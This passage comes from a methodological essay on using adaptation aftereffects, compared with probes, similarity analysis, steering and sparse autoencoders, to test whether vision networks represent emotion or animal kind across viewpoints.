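The brain probably also handles a change of position more easily than a change of viewpoint. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) describes experiments in which changing the viewpoint or lighting of an object disrupted the brain's adaptation to it more than changing its position or size did.

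An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much transfer comes from the architecture alone. Random weights can preserve a surprising amount. When Schwartz and colleagues tested an untrained network, a readout from its second block identified 13.6% of faces at a new angle. Guessing would give 1.4%, and the network trained on identity reached 22.7%. If an untrained network's late layer had a transfer ratio of 0.6 for expression, a ratio of 0.75 in the trained network would be much less impressive than it first seemed.

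The experimenter can also slide the frontal adapter sideways without turning the head. If the moved adapter produces the same shift as an unmoved one, the layer is insensitive to position. Any further reduction in the shift when the head turns must come from changes in the shapes of the features or in which parts of the face are visible.

Mirror symmetry can also make transfer easy. Most faces are nearly symmetrical, so a face turned 30 degrees left looks much like a reflection of the same face turned 30 degrees right. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) reports that convolutional networks can respond similarly to two such views. Rajesh and colleagues found a related effect. In every architecture they compared, an image and its left–right reflection produced more similar activations than an image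 and its top–bottom reflection. Plain vision transformers matched the brain most closely.

In *View-symmetric representations of faces in human and artificial neural networks*, Zhu, Watson and colleagues describe mirror symmetry as a possible intermediate stage between coding that is specific to one view and coding that is the same for all views. A layer at this stage could pass a test that used only reflected views. Benton and colleagues tested adaptation in people between opposite three-quarter views, so repeating that part of their experiment exactly on a network could give a misleading result.

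The six angles in the design make it possible to detect transfer caused by mirror symmetry. The views at 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right are 60 degrees apart and are reflections of each other. The frontal view and the view at 60 degrees right are also 60 degrees apart, but they are not reflections. If the aftereffect transfers well between the first pair and poorly between the second, mirror symmetry is the best explanation.

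### Texture and colour

A tabby cat's fur looks like tabby fur from every angle, even though the stripes change direction and become narrower near the edges of the body. A layer that responds to fur texture could therefore show an aftereffect that transfers across views, breeds and positions, without representing cats or even the shape of a cat.

There are good reasons to expect this in object networks. *Making Sense of CNNs* cites an experiment in which convolutional networks trained on ImageNet relied more on texture than on shape. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, point out that networks can classify ImageNet photographs very well using either one. *MindSet* explains that texture and shape nearly always occur together in photographs, so a network that uses texture can predict the responses of a brain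 that uses shape.

*MindSet* also includes silhouettes and line drawings in which the top of an object is flipped from left to right. This disrupts the overall shape but keeps most local features intact. People are much worse at recognising the flipped objects, while networks typically do about as well as before. So even without texture, a network may use local pieces of an outline.

The most direct control is to swap the textures, putting tabby fur on a dog's body and a dog's coat on a cat's body, and to use these animals as adapters. Let S be the boundary shift that comes from shape and F the shift from fur. If the two effects add, a dog with its own coat produces a shift of S + F toward the dog end, and a dog with tabby fur produces S − F.

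Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an object network's late layer has a shift of 12 steps when a dog adapter matches the test series in viewpoint, and 9 steps when the dog is turned by 60 degrees. The transfer ratio is 0.75, as in the emotion example. The experimenter then turns a dog with tabby fur by the same angle, and the boundary moves 5 steps toward the cat end, a shift of −5.

S + F = 9 and S − F = −5, so S = 2 and F = 7

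Shape therefore accounts for only two of the nine steps, and most of the aftereffect that transferred across views came from adapting to fur. Without the swapped adapters, the ratio of 0.75 would have looked like good evidence that the network represents kind.

Another control gives every animal the same plain grey surface. Fur then can't distinguish dogs from cats, so any remaining aftereffect must come from shape or shading. But a network trained on photographs may classify grey animals poorly, so a missing aftereffect would be informative only if the readout could still tell dogs from cats. Shading may also be hard for these networks to interpret. Rajesh and colleagues tested whether some units can separate a surface's pattern from its shape, as some neurons in the brain can, and found that this ability was almost absent in every architecture.

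For emotion, skin texture is a smaller problem because the same skin appears on the happy face and the angry one. Teeth are a more serious problem because a broad smile contains a bright patch that is visible from most angles, and a network could adapt to that patch. The experimenter should include happy faces with closed mouths and angry faces with bared teeth. If the bright patch causes the aftereffect, adapting to an angry face with bared teeth should produce the aftereffect expected from a happy face.

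### Mouth shape and other local features

The slope of a smile also changes little when the head turns slightly. A 30-degree turn changes a 15-degree slope to only about 17 degrees, and an edge detector that responds to one of these slopes will respond almost as strongly to the other.

Distances between facial features can also stay the same when the head turns. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) tested two face networks on faces they had altered. They either replaced the eyes or mouth with another person's, or changed the distance between the eyes or between the nose and the mouth. Both changes affected the networks, but changing the distances affected them more. A smile raises the corners of the mouth toward the nose, and turning the head sideways leaves this vertical distance unchanged. A network could therefore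 adapt to a short distance between nose and mouth and show a large aftereffect across views.

To estimate how much local features can explain, the experimenter should run the whole procedure on simple systems that represent only local features. The simplest treats every pixel as a unit that adapts. Another applies a fixed set of filters that detect edges at different angles and sizes, and averages each filter's responses along horizontal strips of the image. This second baseline records the height and slope of every edge but not its horizontal position, so its adaptation should transfer quite well when a head turns. If its transfer ratio is as high as that of the network's late layer, the viewpoint test has provided no evidence that the late layer represents anything beyond edges.

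A stronger baseline is a network that analyses an image only in small patches. Funke and colleagues tested one, BagNet-33, on a task that seemed to require a view of the whole image. The task was to decide whether a picture contained a closed outline. An ordinary network trained on the task was correct for 99.95% of new pictures. BagNet-33, which combines evidence from patches 33 pixels wide, still reached nearly 90%. It succeeded because open outlines often contained a short line with a free end, whereas the other lines with free ends were all too long to fit in one patch.

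However, the ordinary network did not seem to depend on this trick. When Funke and colleagues added shorter lines that made the free ends uninformative, BagNet-33 failed but the ordinary network still did well. In an adaptation experiment, a high transfer ratio in a patch-based network would show only that local features could explain the aftereffect. The experimenter should therefore look for adapters that affect the two networks differently.

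Viewing a face from below could provide such an adapter. A mouth curves around the teeth, so its corners lie further back than its centre. When the camera moves down, the centre appears to rise relative to the corners. Suppose that each corner is 2.5 cm to the side of the centre and 2 cm further back, and that a smile lifts the corners by 0.67 cm, which gives a slope of 15 degrees from the front. From 30 degrees below, the height of the corners relative to the centre is

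0.67 × cos 30° − 2 × sin 30° ≈ −0.42 cm

The corners of the mouth now appear lower than its centre, and each half slopes down by about 10 degrees. The face is smiling, but its mouth looks like a frown in the picture. An edge-based system that adapted to this picture should judge a neutral frontal face to be happier, while a system that adapted to the smile should judge it to be angrier.

This test resembles Xu and colleagues' test with an upside-down cartoon face, but it is fairer for a network, whose training data may include no upside-down faces but probably includes some photographs taken from below. The readout must first classify the face seen from below as happy.

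### Opposite adapters at two views

The experimenter can also adapt the network to both emotions at once, each at a different view. A happy frontal face should alternate with an angry face turned 60 degrees to the right, switching every one or two time steps so that the last face shown does not dominate. The test faces appear at both angles.

As with contingent aftereffects in people, separate units for the two views would let the two boundaries move in opposite directions, while shared units would make the adapters' effects cancel out. Because cancellation looks the same as a failure to adapt, the experimenter needs a comparison in which the face is happy at both angles, so that the two effects add.

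We can predict the results from the earlier example if we assume that each adapter has half its usual effect, because it is present half the time, and that transfer is equally strong in both directions.

| Adapters | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Happy at both angles | (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 | (12 + 9)/2 = 10.5 |
| Happy from the front, angry when turned | (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 | (12 − 9)/2 = 1.5 |

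The early layer's shifts are nearly the same in both conditions, because an adapter at one angle hardly affects judgements at the other. In the late layer, the effects of opposite emotions mostly cancel, and the small remaining shift suggests that some of its units, or some of the units that feed it, are specific to a view.

This comparison avoids a weakness of the transfer ratio. Frontal faces may activate a network more strongly than turned faces, and stronger adapters suppress more, so a high ratio might partly reflect the strength of the adapter. When the faces alternate, the network receives the same two views for the same time in both conditions, and only the expression of the turned face differs. The controls for mouth shape are still necessary, because edges that look alike from both angles would also cancel.

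### What each pattern of results supports

The results are easiest to interpret together because each control tests a different explanation. The table assumes that the readout was accurate at every angle before adaptation.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The aftereffect disappears whenever the view changes | The layer adapted to features specific to one view. Other layers may still represent the property independently of view. |
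| It transfers equally well in an untrained network | The architecture produces the transfer, and training need not have contributed. |
| It transfers between reflected views but not between other views equally far apart | The layer treats mirror images alike. |
| It transfers with the readout trained on all views but not with readouts trained on single views | The readout combined units that are each informative at only some angles. |
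| It follows the fur when the experimenter swaps textures | The layer adapted to texture, not to kind. |
| Pixels, edge filters or a patch-based network show the same pattern, including for faces from below | Local features are enough to explain the result. |
| A pug has the same effect as a cat | The layer adapted to muzzle length or a similar feature. |
| It transfers within one person or breed but not to others | The layer may represent individuals from several angles, but there is no evidence that it represents emotion or kind in general. |
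| Opposite adapters at two views shift the boundaries in opposite directions | At least some of the units that adapted are specific to a view. |
| It transfers across views and across people or breeds in the trained network only, survives swapped textures and views from below, and opposite adapters cancel | The layer has learned something common to varied examples of the emotion or kind. This is the strongest evidence the design can provide, although a complex shape that always accompanies the property could still explain it. |

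## What adaptation adds to other ways of reading a network

An experimenter who runs the viewpoint test on a network can also record the activation of every unit. Psychologists can't do this with people, which is a large part of why they study aftereffects. Even a brain scanner can't record each neuron separately. In *Repetition suppression*, a review of the brain-imaging version of the method, Barron, Garvert and Behrens (2016) note that a single point in a typical scan contains more than 100,000 neurons. So a sceptic could ask why anyone would infer a network's activations from its aftereffects.

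### Predicting the aftereffect without adapting the network

In the simplest case, adaptation adds no new information about the network, because measurements made before adaptation already determine the aftereffect. The derivation below is the author's own.

The calculation for the gender experiment assumed that only the readout's layer adapts and that the readout has no constant term. Keeping the first assumption but adding a constant term c makes the score for anger

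z(x) = c + Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(x)

where rᵢ(x) is unit i's response before adaptation and wᵢ is the readout's weight on it. If the grey image doesn't activate these units and they all stay active when the test face appears, adapter A subtracts κrᵢ(A) from each unit's response, where κ is about 0.27 as before. Then

change in score = −κ Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(A) = −κ[z(A) − c]

The constant term is not a unit, so it doesn't adapt. An adapter exactly on the boundary, where z(A) = 0, therefore still changes the score by κc. Comparing an angry adapter with a happy one cancels this shift, because it is the same in both conditions.

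The result depends only on how the readout scores the adapter, not on the test face, so the viewpoint test adds nothing in this case. The table gives an invented example with c = 1 and a frontal test series whose scores rise evenly from −6 (happy) to 6 (angry).

| Adapter | Score before adaptation | Predicted boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Angry, frontal | 6 | 61.3 |
| Happy, frontal | −6 | 34.3 |
| Angry, turned | 4.5 | 57.9 |
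| Happy, turned | −3.5 | 39.9 |

Half the distance between the boundaries is 13.5 steps for frontal adapters and 9 for turned ones, so the transfer ratio is 9/13.5, or 0.67. The readout's scores for the happy and angry faces differ by 12 when the faces are frontal and by 8 when they are turned, which gives the same ratio. A researcher could therefore get the ratio without adaptation, by measuring how well the readout separates the two expressions in each view.

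In a real layer, many units are silent for any given image. A unit can't lose more than its whole response, so the exact result for a single adapting layer is

change in score = −Σᵢ wᵢ min(rᵢ(x), κrᵢ(A))

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. Now the test face matters, because a unit contributes only if it responds to both faces. This is what psychologists hope an aftereffect will measure. But the experimenter can still calculate it from recordings of the unadapted network.

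Rigotti and Fusi (2016), in *Estimating the dimensionality of neural responses with fMRI Repetition Suppression*, derived a related result for brain scans. In their model, a neuron's response to the first of two stimuli reduces its input during the second. If the neuron's output grows exponentially with its input and the suppression is weak, the total drop in the signal is proportional to

Σᵢ rᵢ(A) rᵢ(x)

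This sum is large when the same neurons respond strongly to both stimuli. If the output grows linearly instead, the drop can't be used to measure how much the two responses overlap, as in the first formula above. Rigotti and Fusi wanted to use these drops to estimate how many independent response patterns a brain area can produce, and the method worked in simulations with 25 stimuli. The method is useful for brains because a scanner can't record rᵢ for each neuron, but in a network one can compute the sum directly.

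### Suppression in several layers

The sceptic's argument is weaker when several layers adapt. Activity lost in an early layer affects the readout only through the layers in between, and those layers may amplify the effect, reverse it or remove it.

Suppose two networks have identical first three layers, and one unit in the third layer responds to angry faces. In the first network, later layers pass this unit's activity on to the final layer. In the second, every weight on this unit's output is zero. A classifier trained on the third layer would detect anger equally well in both networks. But if only the third layer adapts, the boundary measured in the final layer can move in the first network and not in the second. The aftereffect shows whether later stages use the information, which a classifier trained on the third layer can't show.

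For weak suppression, the one-layer formula extends to the whole network:

change in score ≈ −κ Σᵢ gᵢ(x) rᵢ(A)

The sum now covers the units in every adapting layer. The gradient gᵢ(x) is the rate at which the score would rise with a small increase in unit i's input while the network is shown the test face. It equals the weight wᵢ for an active unit in the readout layer. For an earlier unit, it depends on all the later weights and on which later units the test face activates.

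Standard software computes gradients quickly, so a sceptic could also use them to predict weak aftereffects. The approximation gets worse as suppression grows stronger, because units stop responding and the gradients change. Suppression in early layers also reduces later layers' responses to the adapter, so those layers adapt less than the formula assumes. Suppression in the gender experiment is strong, so there may be no reliable alternative to running the adapted network.

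It therefore makes sense to calculate the one-layer prediction first and report how far the measured aftereffect departs from it. If the two agree, a simple classifier would have given the same information. A large difference shows that the route through the layers affects the aftereffect, but not that the route has anything to do with anger.

### Probes and similarity analysis

Setting aside the dispute about what "represent" means, researchers can also test whether a network represents anger in other ways, such as with a linear probe, which is the same kind of classifier as the readout. If the probe recognises anger in new people or from new viewpoints, the layer contains information about anger that a weighted sum can extract.

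A network might never use the information that a probe can decode from it. Schwartz and colleagues' probes could decode expressions from a network trained only on identity, but it is unknown whether the network used that information.

Similarity analysis compares a layer's activations for many pairs of images without training a classifier. If images of two different angry people produce more similar activations than images of one person looking angry and happy, the layer groups faces by emotion more than by identity. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) explains that the full set of distances between responses describes the information available to any classifier, linear or not. Comparing these distances doesn't require matching individual neurons, so researchers can compare a brain area with a network layer that has a different number of units.

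A property can have little effect on the overall distances between a layer's activations and still be easy for a probe to extract. In Colón and colleagues' face network, viewpoint affected the activations more than expression did, yet probes could recognise expressions.

Kriegeskorte and Wei also point out that differently tuned sets of neurons can produce the same distances. Adaptation can distinguish some of these systems. In the invented example below, each system has two units, and κ is 0.27.

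| | Response to angry face | Response to happy face | Distance between them | Response to happy face after angry adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | (0, 1) |
| System 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 1.41 | (0.46, 1.73) |

In System 1, different units respond to the two expressions, so adapting to anger does not change the response to the happy face. In System 2, both units respond to both expressions. Similarity analysis gives the same distance between the expressions in both systems. In a network, the raw activations show the difference between the systems directly, so adaptation is more useful here for studying brains than networks. Barron and colleagues add that results from adaptation and activity-pattern analysis were highly correlated in the few brain-imaging studies that used both.

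### Steering, ablation and sparse features

An experimenter can test whether a network uses information about anger by changing its activations and observing the output. Suppose v is a direction that distinguishes angry faces from happy ones, with one number for each unit. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activations, and ablation removes their component along v. If steering toward anger makes the network classify neutral faces as angry, the direction has a causal effect on the output.

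Neuroscientists can do something similar in monkeys. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used networks whose units lie on a flat sheet, with similar units close together, as in the brain. They matched sites on the sheet to electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques by comparing responses to 4,000 images. For a chosen site, they generated a series of seven images that gradually changed the site's activity. The monkeys judged which end of the series an image resembled more, and on some trials a weak current stimulated the site.

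The network's predictions of how the current would shift the monkeys' choices correlated with the actual shifts (r = 0.53), although it tended to predict larger shifts than occurred. In a second experiment, stimulation moved one monkey's choices significantly in the intended direction. The researchers couldn't repeat this with the other monkey because the signals from its electrodes had deteriorated. The experiments didn't involve anger, but their image series and shifts in choices closely resemble those of an adaptation experiment.

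In a single layer whose units stay active, adaptation is itself a kind of steering. The suppression rule subtracts κ times the adapter's activations, so it steers the network away from everything in that picture. The difference between the happy and angry conditions amounts to steering along

r(angry) − r(happy)

This difference is also a simple choice for v. In that case, adaptation is a less precise version of steering.

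Steering requires the experimenter to choose a direction. Experimenters can use a sparse autoencoder to look for candidate directions without specifying a concept in advance. This small network learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained one on CLIP, a model that links images with text. ("Adaptation" in their title means adjusting a model for a new task.) Their autoencoder turned the 768 activations for each image patch into 49,152 features.

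Lim and colleagues interpreted each feature by looking at the images that activated it most. One responded to hens, another to dogs' noses and a third to the word "MILK". Many of the rarely active features had no clear meaning. To test whether features affected the model's answers, the researchers removed some and measured how well the model classified images. They found that the features carried information that distinguished classes of object.

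To test for a representation of anger with an autoencoder, researchers would look for a feature that responds to angry faces of many people at many angles, then remove it and see whether the model's judgements change. Failing to find such a feature wouldn't show that the model lacks a representation of anger, because the autoencoder may have split anger among several features or failed to learn it.

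| Method | What the experimenter changes | What a positive result shows about anger | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Only the images | A weighted sum of one layer's activations can identify anger | Whether the network uses this information |
| Similarity analysis | Only the images | The layer groups faces partly by anger | Whether the grouping affects the output |
| Steering or ablation | Activations along a chosen direction | The direction affects judgements of anger | Whether the direction also carries other properties |
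| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing at first, then selected features | A feature responds to anger and affects the output | Whether its apparent meaning is correct |
| Adaptation | The recent images, once the suppression rule is in place | Units that respond to the adapter affect later judgements of anger | Which of the adapter's properties matter |

### One experiment for people, monkeys and networks

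Of these methods, adaptation is the easiest to apply in the same form to people and networks. A person can look at an angry face and press a key, but nobody can ablate a direction in that person's visual system. Even the comparable experiment in monkeys required implanted electrodes and a separate matching procedure for each animal. Similarity analysis also works across species, but researchers need brain recordings to compare neural responses.

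Sawamura, Georgieva and colleagues (2005) used brain scans to compare adaptation to objects in awake monkeys and humans (*Using functional magnetic resonance imaging to assess adaptation and size invariance*). Barron and colleagues report that suppression in a human area that responds to object shape is comparable to suppression in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex.

The other advantage is that the stimuli define part of the manipulation. An experimenter can adapt a network to anger by showing it an angry face, without first deciding how the network encodes anger. Steering requires that decision, and a poor choice of direction can make the experiment fail. Adapting a network still requires choosing a suppression rule, its strength and the layers in which it acts. To compare the network fairly with people, the experimenter should set these beforehand, since adjusting them afterwards could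 produce a match that provides little evidence about the network.

The comparison can also be much more detailed than a single boundary shift. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish models that match people's overall accuracy from those that make errors on the same images as people, which is a stricter requirement. In a similarly strict test of adaptation, the same pairs of adapter and test face would have to produce large and small aftereffects in both people and the network. A network whose suppression rule is too strong might reproduce this pattern but not the average size of the human effect.

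A match in behaviour doesn't establish that the mechanism is the same. *Recurrent network contributions to visual response dynamics in macaque IT* more directly tests the rule that Vinken and colleagues used. Researchers fitted the rule's settings to the responses of individual monkey neurons to pictures, then used them to predict how the same neurons would respond to direct stimulation with light. The fitted settings predicted responses to weak stimulation but not to stronger stimulation. The rule may therefore describe how a neuron adapts to ordinary pictures without capturing everything that controls its activity.

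### Fatigue affects everything the adapter activates

Adapting a network to an angry face suppresses units that respond to the anger, but also units that respond to the face's age, skin colour, pose or beard. Ablating a well-chosen anger direction would leave most of these other properties intact, so an experimenter who already has such a direction has little reason to use adaptation instead.

Comparing happy and angry adapters helps control for features such as a beard, because the same bearded man can pose for both. In the one-layer formula, the beard's effects cancel exactly if the beard activates the units equally in both pictures and the units stay active. In a deep network, these effects may not cancel. Suppose a unit responds to beards and also slightly to anger. The angry adapter might suppress the unit enough to silence it when the test face appears, while the happy adapter leaves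 it active. Later layers would then receive different information about the beard in the two conditions, which could affect the anger score.

One possible compromise is to apply the suppression rule to the features of a sparse autoencoder rather than the network's units. The adapter would still suppress features for beards and poses, but the experimenter could list the suppressed features and restore them one at a time. If restoring the beard feature left the aftereffect unchanged and restoring an anger feature removed it, the result would be much easier to interpret than an ordinary aftereffect. However, this interpretation would depend on the autoencoder having found the right features.

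### Suppression that does not follow tuning

Neuroscientists have long used repetition suppression, the weaker response to a repeated stimulus, to infer what neurons are tuned to. If a brain area responds less to an angry woman after an angry man, they may conclude that some neurons respond to both. The method assumes that suppression is stronger the more similarly the neurons respond to the two stimuli.

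*Selectivity of Neuronal Adaptation Does Not Match Response Selectivity* (Sawamura, Orban and Vogels, 2006) showed that single neurons in macaques responded less to an image when it was repeated than when it followed a different image that excited the neuron equally. The neurons' adaptation was therefore more selective than their responses. A neuron could respond equally to two angry faces and still show reduced transfer between them, so a low transfer ratio may underestimate what the two faces share.

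Barron and colleagues attribute this to weakened inputs, as in the example of units U, V and D. They argue that scans can still measure tuning, because neurons receive most of their input from neighbours one or two millimetres away, often within the same point of the scan. This argument doesn't apply to a standard image network, where a layer receives all its input from earlier layers. When every layer adapts, a transfer ratio measured in one layer partly reflects how selectively the earlier layers respond. Letting one layer adapt at a time separates that layer's selectivity from the selectivity of earlier layers.

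Vinken and colleagues found a related mismatch in their network, where a strong preference for faces did not make a unit's adaptation more specific to a particular face. The network's adaptation to faces was less specific than a monkey's, and they wanted to know whether this was because the monkey recordings came from a brain area full of face-selective neurons. So they picked out the 2,777 units in the fifth layer that most strongly preferred faces to objects. The response to a new face exceeded the response to a repeated one by 0.06 in these units, compared with 0.07 in the whole layer.

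Adaptation can also make neurons appear tuned to something new. Barron and colleagues describe neurons in visual area V4 that became selective for the direction of motion after adaptation in another area changed the balance of their inputs. Someone who measured only the adapted responses might conclude that V4 normally codes direction.

There is also evidence that suppression follows tuning reasonably well across large groups of neurons. In *Forward models demonstrate that repetition suppression is best modelled by local neural scaling*, Alink, Abdulrahman and Henson (2018) compared twelve models of how repetition might change neurons' responses. Only one could reproduce all six patterns they found in two brain-imaging experiments. In that model, repetition scales down a neuron's responses by an amount that depends on how far the stimulus is from the neuron's preferred one. This supports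 using suppression to study groups of neurons, but it doesn't contradict the mismatch between suppression and tuning in single neurons.

The details of the suppression rule are less certain. Kuravi and Vogels (2017), in *Effect of adapter duration on repetition suppression in inferior temporal cortex*, varied the adapter from 300 to 3,000 milliseconds and found no difference in the average suppression of the test response, although longer adapters should suppress neurons more if neurons tire with use. Longer adapters increased suppression at the start of the response but reduced it later. Showing a short adapter several times did increase suppression, so suppression had not already reached its limit.

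With the settings and 50-millisecond time step that Vinken and colleagues used, a steadily driven unit builds up almost three times as much suppression in 3,000 milliseconds as in 300. A rule that matches monkey neurons at one adapter duration may therefore fail at another, so an experimenter who compares a network with these neurons should vary the duration.
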